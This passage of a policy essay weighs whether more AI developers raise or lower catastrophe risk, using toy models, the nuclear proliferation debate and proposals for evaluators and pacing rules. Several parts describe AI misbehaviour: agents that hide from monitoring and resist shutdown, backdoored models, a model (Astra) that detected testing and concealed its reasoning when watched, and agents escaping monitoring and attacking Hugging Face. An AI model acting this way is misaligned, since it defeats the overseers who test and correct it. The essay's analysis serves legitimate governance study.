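If very powerful systems fought each other, people could become what Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a "civilian casualty" of the conflict. The systems might divert power supplies or damage hospitals' computers to weaken each other, even if many of them wished people well. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still tentatively prefer many systems to one, but they accept that they would prefer one if lasting conflict were likely enough. The experiments cannot establish how likely it is, because a quarrel over a programming language is weak evidence of whether superintelligent systems would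 expect to lose less by bargaining than by fighting.

### How people could lose influence without a rebellion

Even if the systems neither collude nor fight, people could lose control because competition rewards those who hand decisions to AI. In a 2021 essay on "multipolar failure", Andrew Critch imagined companies that automate their management and trade mainly with one another, until people can no longer stop them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that economies and governments could slip out of human control through many small steps.

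Suppose three delivery companies each charge $10 a parcel and spend $9.50, leaving a profit of $0.50. Each uses an AI system to set its prices, routes and contracts. That $9.50 includes $0.40 for managers who check the system's decisions. Without the managers, the system's mistakes would cost the company an extra $0.10 a parcel.

One company stops the checks. Its cost per parcel falls to $9.20, so it can cut its price to $9.70, keep its $0.50 profit and win customers. The other two have to match the price. If they keep their managers, they earn only $0.20 per parcel, so they stop the checks as well. All three now make the same profit per parcel as before, and customers pay less. If only one company brought its managers back, it would lose more than half its profit.

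Every director might have preferred to keep the managers. These managers may have caught problems that cost the company nothing, such as a route that sent lorries past a school, which the $0.10 figure does not include. Replacing the managers becomes harder to reverse once suppliers and customers automate too, because their systems can renegotiate contracts in seconds, and a manager who needs a day to approve one would cost far more than $0.40. The people who used to do the job have also moved on, and nobody else has learned it.

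The AI systems in this scenario do what their owners ask. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the same process in public institutions, which come to see human judgment as slow and expensive and remove it without malice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even if the teams' output drifts away from what people value.

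In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people become richer while this happens. The share of income that goes to human labour falls towards zero, but people still receive money from investments or the government. Economic growth looks excellent, but more and more of it serves AI operations, such as building computing infrastructure for purposes that no longer matter to people. Institutions would also have less reason to listen to the public once they no longer needed its work or the taxes on its wages.

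An additional AI developer makes this harder to prevent in one respect. A sole developer could refuse to sell any system that runs a company without human approval, but if there were several developers, the delivery companies could buy from one that allowed it. The number of developers is not the main cause, though, because competition between the delivery companies would create the same pressure if a single developer sold to all three without requiring human approval.

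### Replies to the slow-loss argument

Handing over a decision can leave people better off, as it does for most airline passengers, who do not fly the plane. *Who's in Charge?* likewise treats deference to AI as harmful only when it distorts people's beliefs, values or actions. If shareholders can still replace the system and customers can still choose another company, the delivery firms may simply be serving people more cheaply. This argument is convincing for one firm in an economy that people still run, but it is weaker once shareholders rely on AI for information about how the firm is doing and every alternative supplier works the same way.

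AI systems that each serve their owner faithfully may also fail to protect everyone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested this in simulated grid worlds, where an AI assistant helped one person while a second person stood by. The bystander lost influence in 96% of the generated settings when a capable assistant inferred its user's goal and pursued it, and in 27% when it instead tried to maximise its user's power to shape events. These worlds are small and artificial, so the percentages do not carry over to an economy, but the assistant harmed the bystander without being hostile to them.

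A law could require all three delivery companies to keep their managers. None would then lose customers by keeping them, and the price would return to $10. People who consider slow loss avoidable often have such common rules in mind, and trustworthy AI advisers might help voters and officials see when they need one. But competition between countries could undermine the rule, because a foreign company not bound by it could charge $9.70. Bostrom similarly expected businesses employing digital workers to move to wherever the law was loosest. A government could enforce the rule at home for parcels, which somebody has to deliver locally, but enforcing it for software or finance would be much harder.

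Nobody has yet measured the process well enough to say whether it has begun. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that researchers still need to define slow loss of influence formally, find the thresholds beyond which it becomes critical, and test possible remedies. A regulator could count how often the delivery companies' managers overrule the system, but a fall from one decision in ten to one in a thousand could mean that the managers had stopped paying attention or that the system had stopped making mistakes.

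## How the answer shifts with the weight given to each harm

Much of the dispute over the number of AI developers arises because people fear different harms. People who mainly fear accidents or misuse by outsiders should want few developers, while people who mainly fear abuse by those who control AI should want many.

The rule has exceptions. More developers can reduce accidents if they find one another's faults, and they offer little protection against tyranny if they all obey the same government. The rule also fits the slow loss of human influence poorly, because competition among ordinary companies could cause that loss no matter who supplied their AI.

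The kind of participation matters too. The likely effects on each harm are as follows.

| Kind of participation | Accident | Misuse by outsiders | Abuse by those in control | Slow loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More frontier developers | Usually higher: more systems and more racing | Slightly higher: thieves can pick the weakest security | Lower if rivals are strong, independent and willing to resist | Higher: buyers can avoid a supplier that insists on human approval |
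| A frontier developer in another country | Higher: a common rule needs two governments | Higher if the new government is lax | Lower between states, little change within each | Higher: automated business can move abroad |
| Open weights | Uncertain: more research, but more unmonitored copies | Higher, above all for biological weapons | Slightly lower: customers depend less on a supplier, but chips still decide who is strongest | Higher: the developer cannot require human approval |
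| Wider use through a service | Slightly higher: more agents at work | Higher, but the developer can monitor and ban users | Little change: the developer keeps control | Higher: companies hand over more decisions |
| A wider say in oversight | Lower: more people look for faults | Lower if inspectors keep secrets | Lower if inspectors can act on what they find | Lower if it leads to rules that bind everyone |

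A person could oppose open weights and still want more frontier developers, or the reverse. Someone who fears an engineered pandemic has more reason to worry about one model with published weights than about another company that guards its weights well. Someone in Europe who fears losing access to American models would prefer the published model to another such company.

### Small and large dangerous groups

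The simple rule treats accident and misuse as separate harms. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) proposed dropping this distinction. Someone who misuses AI as a tool carries out the harmful plan themselves, but once AI systems act as agents, a person misuses one by giving it a goal and leaving it to work alone.

Suppose a criminal orders an agent to take over a bank's computers, and another agent tries to do the same because its training gave it a goal nobody intended. After the criminal's order, the two agents may behave identically, looking for a way in, hiding from monitoring and trying to stop anyone from switching them off. The bank needs the same defences against both.

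Ngo finds similar overlaps in technical work. A developer that monitors users for misuse can use much of the same system to monitor the AI. A model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger someone has planted, resembles a model that behaves well until it sees a chance to pursue its own goals, because in both cases a rare input radically changes what the model does. *AI-enabled coups*, an online post about small groups seizing power, likewise finds that most of its scenarios apply to an AI takeover, as do many of the remedies, such as audits for secret loyalties and security against insiders.

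Ngo prefers to speak of a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that tries to take power illegitimately. It could be a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation, and outsiders may not need to know whether its humans or its AIs are in charge. The coalition's size matters more for policy. People who fear small coalitions worry about AI spreading, while people who fear large ones worry about AI becoming centralised.

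Ngo's example is biological weapons. If terrorists are the main danger, publishing a capable model's weights could give them help they would otherwise lack, which is a reason to keep the weights closed. But Ngo thinks most of the worst biological weapons probably come from state militaries. Those states will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes it, and open models could help everyone else prepare a defence, so concern about states is a reason to publish the weights.

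Whether to publish a model depends on the size of each danger. Suppose, for illustration, that publishing it adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a terrorist pandemic, and that the defences people build with it prevent a fifth of the pandemics that state weapons would cause. If the yearly chance of a state-made pandemic is 0.5%, publication prevents 0.1 points of risk and adds 0.2, so it does more harm than good. If the chance is 2%, publication prevents 0.4 points, so the total risk falls.

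Two of the assumptions behind the state case are doubtful. A great power may have strong AI of its own, but a poorer state with a weapons programme might not, and open weights would help it just as they would help terrorists. The defensive benefit is also uncertain, because vaccines are slow to make. Ngo's example shows that fear of biological weapons is not necessarily a reason to oppose open weights, but it is not enough to justify publishing them.

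The distinction between accident and misuse also remains useful for choosing some remedies. The threat of prison may deter a criminal but not an AI system with goals of its own. A method that makes AI obey its owner would prevent many accidents but would not stop an owner who gives it terrible orders. A group's size can also be a misleading guide to its resources, since a few people with exclusive access to a developer's best systems have the resources of a large group.

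*Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* criticizes the same distinction for a different reason. It argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of doing so for a large personal benefit. "Accident" makes the result sound unforeseeable, and "misuse" suggests that someone intended harm. Neither word describes a developer that sees the danger and speeds up anyway, as developers in the race models do.

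### A calculation with both harms

A toy calculation can combine an argument for few developers with an argument for many. If each of n developers independently has a probability p of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which rises as n grows.

Suppose also that whoever controls the leading developer has a probability q of trying to seize power, and that each of the other n − 1 developers has a separate probability b of stopping the attempt. The chance of an unchecked seizure is q(1 − b)^(n − 1). If the two outcomes are equally bad, the best number of developers is the one that gives the lowest value of

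1 − (1 − p)^n + q(1 − b)^(n − 1).

With q at 20% and b at 50%, the totals are as follows. All the inputs are invented.

| Number of developers | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 12.0% | 19.8% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 19.3% | 53.8% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 21.0% | 61.5% |
| 5 | 6.2% | 23.9% | 68.5% |
| 6 | 6.5% | 27.1% | 74.4% |

The total is lowest with five developers if p is 1%, with three if p is 5%, and with one if p is 20%. (It counts a world that suffers both harms twice, so it is slightly higher than the chance of suffering at least one.)

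Each extra developer provides half as much protection as the one before. The second cuts the chance of an unchecked seizure from 20% to 10%, the third cuts it to 5%, and the fourth to 2.5%. But when p is small, each adds almost as much accident risk as the one before. If p is between about 11% and 89%, even the second developer does more harm than good.

Two people who agree on all these probabilities can still want different numbers of developers. At p = 5%, someone who considers a seizure of power four times as bad as an accident would want five developers, while someone who considers an accident four times as bad, perhaps because it would kill everyone, would want one. People disagree about which is worse. *AI-enabled coups* argues that one person taking over the world might be even worse than AI taking over.

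Correlated failures make a larger field safer in this calculation. If all developers fail together or not at all, the accident risk stays at p however many there are, and each new rival lowers the total even when p is 20%. If a shared cause accounts for only half of each developer's risk, the best number of developers rises only from three to four at p = 5%, and from one to two at p = 20%.

Racing has the opposite effect if it makes developers less careful. Suppose each additional rival adds one percentage point to every developer's p. The best number of developers then falls from five to three if a sole developer's p is 1%, and from three to two if it is 5%. The race models differ on how much p would rise, and in some of them a fourth or fifth competitor makes each developer slightly more careful.

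The rivals' resistance may also be correlated. If they either all resist or all stand aside, a third developer adds accident risk without adding protection, so the best number at p = 1% falls from five to two. The formula assumes that only the leader would try to seize power. If every developer had the same 20% chance of trying, the best number at p = 5% would be one, because a second developer might try to seize power as well as defend against it.

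Nobody has measured p, q or b for real developers, so anyone who recommends a particular number of developers is relying on guesses about all three.

### The debate over the spread of nuclear weapons

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether more nuclear states make the world safer. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) rejected the common view that more must be worse. He relied on deterrence, the threat of unbearable punishment for an attacker. A state has little reason to attack if it can win only a little and might lose everything.

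Waltz thought wars often begin with a miscalculation. In 1914, both Germany and France hoped for victory even though they believed their forces were about equal. Nuclear weapons make that mistake less likely, because a leader does not need a precise estimate of the enemy's strength to know a few warheads could destroy several cities. He concluded that a gradual spread would be better than none, and better than a rapid one because states need time to learn to live with the weapons.

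Waltz did not want many great powers, however. When there are two, each knows who threatens it and who has to respond, but among several, alliances shift and each may leave a common danger to the others. He could welcome new nuclear states because he expected them to remain too weak to upset the balance between the United States and the Soviet Union. Applied to AI, his reasoning favors two well-matched leaders and some weaker developers over six equals. In Polborn's race model, by contrast, two competitors can be the worst number.

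Scott Sagan replied that Waltz treated states as if they were careful individuals. In *More Will Be Worse*, he described how large organisations follow fixed routines, search for information only where their experience has taught them to look, and divide into departments with conflicting interests. He doubted that military organisations without strong civilian control would meet the three requirements of stable deterrence: a state with nuclear weapons must not attack a rival that is still building them, both states must have weapons that would survive a surprise attack, and neither may use them by accident or without authority.

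Waltz worried mainly about deliberate attack and trusted deterrence to prevent it. Sagan worried about organisations that fail to do what their leaders want, but he also feared deliberate attack, because he thought officers tend to favour decisive offensive operations and are more willing than civilians to fight now if they expect a worse war later. Waltz and Sagan continued the argument in a later book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, which has the same title as Waltz's paper. In it, Sagan stressed that new nuclear states lack adequate controls over their weapons.

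Arms Control Wonk's blog post *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. This is the earlier point that accident risk compounds, and it settles the matter only if one failure is as bad as the wars that deterrence prevents. Waltz thought that even a nuclear strike in a civil war would be a national tragedy, not an international one.

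The AI breaches of 2026 resemble Sagan's fears more than Waltz's. The companies had strong incentives to avoid these incidents but still lacked good procedures.

Sagan also thought that sharing safety technology with a new nuclear state could backfire if it persuaded the state that it could safely keep a large arsenal ready to launch. Better safeguards might similarly encourage an AI developer to build more dangerous systems sooner. The openness about safety methods that Bostrom favoured may still be good on balance, but a developer could offset part of the benefit by taking more risk.

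The spread of AI differs from the spread of nuclear weapons in several ways, most of which weaken Waltz's case when it is applied to AI. He was writing about a slow spread, with seven nuclear states in the first 35 years, counting India and Israel, but the best open-weight AI models trail the best closed ones by only months. Even someone who accepts his argument for gradual spread would have reason to reject a spread this fast.

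Waltz's argument also depends on old missiles remaining useful. A better missile on one side does not make the other side's obsolete, because missiles are aimed at cities and do not have to fight each other. AI systems might have to fight each other, and if a newer system can disable an older one, a developer that falls behind loses its power to deter. The balance between rivals could then disappear much faster than the nuclear balance would.

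Deterrence also requires a clear threat and someone to punish. Leaders understand what a nuclear warhead does, but AI developers often cannot tell how dangerous their own models are. A government can threaten another state's cities, but it may not be able to find a terrorist group, and an AI system with unintended goals may have nothing it could threaten.

Another difference, according to Asawa and Gonzalez, is that even when weapons programmes were secret, enough independent scientists understood nuclear physics to warn the public and challenge government policy. Fewer and fewer people outside the AI companies understand how the most capable models work. Their essay also notes that AI is far more useful to the civilian economy than a nuclear weapon, so preventing its spread would cost the economy far more. That is a reason to hesitate before restricting AI as strictly as Sagan's argument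 might suggest.

### Three questions of fact

People who weigh accident and tyranny differently may have different values, but often they also disagree about facts. The most important disagreements are about how hard AI is to control, how fast a leading developer pulls away from its rivals, and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

If AI is hard to control, accidents are likely and having few developers looks safer. If control is easy, accidents become rare, but an owner with perfectly obedient AI has more power to abuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call this a tradeoff. They argue that AI with the wrong goals could cause a catastrophe, but also see danger in AI that does what people want. Progress on control can therefore strengthen the case for having rival developers.

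*Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, a forum post, describes how its author's view changed in this way. The author used to believe that humans would not control superhuman AI and that centralised power was fairly safe, and so saw little reason to fear a tyrant with AI. An interview with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, helped change that view. Buterin worried that people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe might put all the power into one organisation that nobody could escape.

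Someone who greatly fears tyranny can still favour centralisation if rival developers seem more dangerous. The author now expects developers to build AI that follows their instructions, because this is easier than giving it good values and appeals more to people who like power. Governments would then probably take over decisions about how to use it. The author still prefers to give obedient AI to a reasonably trustworthy authority, because the alternatives seem even less likely to work.

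This plan also carries a risk that compounds, because a democracy that controls such an AI "only needs to fail once", as the post says. If the chance of a coup were 1% a year, the cumulative chance would be about 10% after ten years and 39% after fifty. The post argues that the arrangement only has to last until people have worked out which values to give the AI.

How fast leads grow mainly affects b, the chance that a rival can stop a seizure of power. If AI starts to automate its own development, a developer that is six months behind may be too weak to resist. If this reduces b from 50% to 10% in the toy calculation, the best number of developers at p = 5% falls from three to one. Fast-growing leads therefore make additional rivals less useful against a sole ruler, even though they make such a ruler more frightening.

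If AI helps defenders more than attackers, the world might survive one dangerous system because other systems could contain it. If a disaster required two developers to fail instead of one, the best number of developers at p = 5% would rise from three to five, and the total risk at the best number would fall from 19.3% to 3.5%. No other change to the calculation described here affects the total as much.

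Whether more developers make the world safer may depend on the harm. *alignment is not all you need*, an online essay, sets out a view on which ordinary malfunctions will mostly disappear as AI becomes more competent, better cybersecurity and existing measures against bioterrorism can handle most misuse, and the hard problem is AI with the wrong goals. Someone who holds this view might accept more open weights for models that nobody expects to escape control, but still want few developers building the strongest systems. Someone who thinks a vaccine would come too late after a bioterrorist attack would not accept more open weights.

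### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries on how severe 24 kinds of risk would be over the next five years. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

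For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this for two scenarios, one in which companies and governments continue as they are and one in which they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. Their average estimates for four of the most severe risks follow.

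| Risk | Experts | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

The experts considered competition and concentration of power about equally dangerous under business as usual, and the small difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance. It is therefore hard to dismiss either as a fringe concern. When experts of all specialities chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included concentration of power, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

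Experts estimated that practical measures would reduce the risk from competition by almost ten percentage points and the risk from concentrated power by seven. One participant called concentration of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. If that is right, rules might reduce the danger from competition more easily than they could break up an established centre of power. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures, so the experts may have had different policies in mind for each risk.

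The percentages cannot replace p and q in the toy calculation. The study's "competitive dynamics" category covers races that lead to unsafe releases, so it overlaps with the accidents and dangerous capabilities that such races might cause. Its "power centralization" category is much broader than a seizure of power, because it includes an unfair distribution of wealth as well as control by a few. A loss of just over $100 billion also counts as a catastrophe, although it is far less serious than human extinction or permanent tyranny.

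The experts may also have overestimated the danger. They study AI risk for a living, some volunteered for the survey, and they had no record of accurate forecasts. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give much higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than proven forecasters do. The experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, which the averages don't show. They were also not asked whether adding or removing a developer would make any of these catastrophes less likely.

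## Ways to gain checks without a faster race

Of the five kinds of participation, only a wider say in oversight seemed likely to reduce all four harms. Giving more people power over the existing developers might therefore offer the protection that rival developers are supposed to provide, without adding another competitor to the race. The main proposals follow.

| Design | Harm it mainly reduces | What it leaves or worsens | What would make it hold |
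|---|---|---|---|
| One builder that licenses access | Accidents from racing | Abuse by the builder or its government | Licensees and courts that the builder cannot ignore |
| A joint international project | Accidents from racing, and abuse by any one member | The project's power over everyone outside it | Voting rules that the host country cannot override |
| Fewer developers, with public support | Accidents | Abuse, because fewer rivals could resist it | A government that keeps newcomers out |
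| A cautious public developer | Accidents, if private rivals slow down too | Abuse by the government that runs it | A mandate that survives political pressure to win |
| Outside evaluators in each company | Accidents and secret abuse | The speed of the race | Independence, and power to stop a release |
| A common rule on pace | Accidents, and misuse if defenders use the extra time | The leaders' advantage, and states that do not join | Inspection and penalties |

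### One builder with many licensees

In the simplest design, one project trains the strongest models and licenses them to many companies, which adapt them and compete for customers. The project has no rivals to race, so it can take its time testing. There are also fewer separately built models that could go wrong, although a flaw in a shared model would reach every company that licenses it at once.

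As the only supplier, the project could also make every licensee keep a person in charge of important decisions. This design addresses the slow loss of human influence more directly than any other here.

Its weakness is that those in control could abuse their power. The licensees compete with one another but not with the project, which could raise its prices, cancel a licence or keep its best model for itself. If the project gave each licensee a copy of the weights, it could no longer cut anyone off, but thieves would have more copies to target. The licensees have some bargaining power as long as the project needs their fees. Once the project's own AI systems could earn more than the fees, or overpower whoever enforced the licences, the licensees would depend on the project's goodwill. Hadshar and Davidson preferred real competition for much the same reason.

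### A joint project and the states outside it

Several governments could instead share control of the single project. How well this protects against abuse depends on the voting rule. Suppose five governments share control, and each has an independent 20% chance of supporting an illegitimate use of the AI. If any one of them could order it alone, the chance of such a use would be 67%. The chance would fall to 5.8% if a majority had to agree, and to 0.03% if all five did.

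Requiring unanimity also blocks good decisions. If each of the five governments had a 90% chance of supporting an urgent repair, a majority would approve it 99% of the time, but all five would approve it only 59% of the time. The members could therefore require unanimity for any use of force but let any one government order a shutdown, accepting that some shutdowns would be needless.

A country that hosts the data centre could send in soldiers and ignore the vote. Members could reduce this danger by dividing the chips among several countries, so that none could run the strongest models alone. Even then, shared control mainly protects the members from one another. Together they might hold a decisive advantage over every other state, and the voting rule would not stop them from agreeing to use it.

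An excluded state would have good reason to start its own project. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper on technology races between states, Stafford and Trager (2022) examine how a leader could persuade a state that is behind to stay out. Regular payments would fail because the leader could stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch, and a state that foresaw this would refuse the deal. A single payment in advance would also fail, since the state could take the money and race anyway.

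Stafford and Trager propose that the leader share some of its discoveries instead. The discoveries keep the other state close enough to resume the race if the sharing stops, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep sharing. In their model, this can work even if neither side can fully monitor the other. But when the reward for being first is high, it works only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small. A leader that is far ahead has little to fear from a race, and a state that is almost level would presumably rather try to win.

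Their precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers help other states with civilian nuclear energy in return for a promise not to seek weapons. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, though military alliances also helped keep the number down. Some critics think the civilian help spread weapons technology. That criticism may apply even more strongly to AI, because a discovery that makes a model better at medicine may also make it better at designing a virus. The bargain also conflicts with Dario Amodei's wish to deny China advanced chips, because it holds only if the state that is behind could start racing again.

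### Fewer developers, or a public one

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, who found that companies race harder in crowded markets, suggest two ways for a government to change the market. The first is to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. The limit should come first because, in their model, extra resources make AGI safer only in a market below the critical size. But because companies welcome subsidies and resist limits on who may compete, a government might start with subsidies and make the race worse.

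The model leaves out that fewer developers means fewer rivals to resist an abuse of power. Someone also has to keep newcomers out. If the government decides which companies may compete, it gains power over all of them, and the companies it chooses have a reason to please it.

The second proposal is a publicly funded developer that puts safety ahead of speed. UChicago Harris reports that such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more cautious, and that Switzerland is advancing a similar model.

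Private companies might not respond that way. In Gan's model, if N developers start level and one of them slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if

Π/B > N(N − 2),

where Π is the winner's prize and B is what every surviving developer receives. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. With three developers, the prize must be worth more than three times B. If a public project joined as a fourth, it would have to be worth more than eight times B, so the newcomer's caution would be less likely to spread. The formula assumes that the public project competes for the prize like everyone else, and it might not.

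A public developer could still be a valuable source of expertise. Its staff could test private models and explain them to courts and legislators without depending on a company for their jobs. But they would depend on the government instead, so they could do little to check it. Political leaders might also order a cautious laboratory to hurry. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins".

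### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei proposed three steps. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators a permanent place inside it, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and pace, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

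The evaluators would have much the same access as employees. They would check whether a company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine training methods as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators could reduce accidents by finding faults that the staff had missed. They might also discover a secret attempt to make a model loyal to one person, which a competitor would be unlikely to see. In their pilot review of OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to escape monitoring, which suggests that this kind of access is useful.

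Evaluators slow a company down only if it listens to them or somebody can make it listen. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes the tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model detected that it was being tested about half the time, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when it learned that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

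In its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic proposed that the law require frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. It also argued that the government should have authority to intervene in the deployment of systems that present significant risks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. An evaluator's warning would matter much more if it could lead to such intervention, just as a bank supervisor has a regulator to turn to.

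Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, described METR as "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" in a post that appears in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article from October, says that METR claims to take no money from AI companies but gets part of its funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. If true, this is a conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that METR has been lenient. METR has published criticism of OpenAI, but that does not settle whether it is independent of Anthropic.

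According to the same article, Anthropic has since hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An auditor that earns $200 million a year from one client has a strong reason to keep that client happy. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the auditors, paying them from a fee on all developers, and moving them between companies every few years.

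But there may not be enough trusted evaluators to rotate. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast episode from September, discusses METR's "monopoly on trust". An organisation that inspected every developer could recognise a fault that several of them shared, but if it overlooked a problem at one company, it would probably overlook the same problem at the others.

### What the White House Accord leaves free

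On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that the company fixes any problems.

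These measures could reduce accidents and make it harder for outsiders to use a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. But the Accord is voluntary and doesn't specify a testing method or a common auditor, so each company can choose who examines it. It sets no penalties and does not require anyone to publish the audit results, as Gan notes. A company that broke its promise might damage its reputation, but only if people found out.

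Gan mainly objects that the Accord audits safety but does not limit speed. To estimate how much audits could achieve, he assumes that they lead every company to devote more of its computing power to safety. The results below are for three developers.

| Computing power used for safety | Computing power used for capability research in a race | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule |
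|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Five times as much computing power makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast, because Gan assumes diminishing returns. The companies also respond to the extra safety by racing harder. In another calculation, audits make safety research 25% more productive without using more computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the companies kept their old pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66% and about a quarter of the benefit is lost.

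The model probably exaggerates this response. In the bottom row of the table, safety and capability research together leave no computing power for customers. Gan's companies accept this because he leaves their income from customers out of what they try to maximise, but real companies need that income. But his basic argument does not depend on the exact figures. An audit can make a fast race safer without reducing what a company gains by finishing first, and this would still be true if a law made all four layers compulsory.

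### A common limit on speed

Two months before the Accord, employees of the leading companies asked for help with the speed of the race in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 employees, including chief executives and chief scientists, published the letter on 28 July. The number of signatories soon reached 1,224, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

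The signatories warned that once AI companies automate their research, capabilities may advance too fast for anyone to understand or control. They said each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to control the pace. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or when to act. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague.

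Amodei went further in September and called for a slower pace. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a group of agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

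*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed variations of the plan within hours. Musk's variation differed from Amodei's. He thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India. That would make misuse by outsiders harder, but the race would continue inside the companies, where rivals could not see it. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

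A common rule must also limit something measurable. Gan's rule limits the share of computing power that each developer uses for capability research. If all three developers kept to 10%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 52%, and at 5% it would fall to 40%. A fairly strict limit on capability research would achieve about as much as raising safety's share to 25% in an unrestricted race.

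*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause, and the other developers should receive a warning and pause related work as well. Companies might accept this more easily than a permanent limit, because nobody has to slow down until a model fails. But the scheme depends on reliable tests, and Astra could often detect when it was being tested.

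Developers would be tempted to cheat on any of these rules. If everyone obeyed, they would all stay level, so even a small secret advance could win the race. Evaluators inside the companies might catch cheating, and Amodei considers them the key to verifying any promise about the pace of development.

A promise made by another country is harder to verify. Amodei describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express. One level is a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, modelled on the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles. The article objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a stronger model looks from outside exactly like one answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban treaty did not cover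 underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance.

If China doesn't join a slowdown, the United States could lose its lead. A Chinese developer that is six months behind would catch up in a year if it kept its pace while American companies halved theirs. It might also slow down, though, if much of its progress comes from copying American models. Amodei would try to protect the lead with export controls on chips and measures against copying, but The New Indian Express points out that this means asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time.

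The article also cites a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a country that is behind may sprint while the leader pauses. In that model, convincing the trailing country that a catastrophe would do great harm removes the danger, but cutting off its chips does not. If that is right, giving China evidence about accidents might achieve more than Amodei's chip controls. Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed his proposal. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

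### When a safety rule is also a cartel

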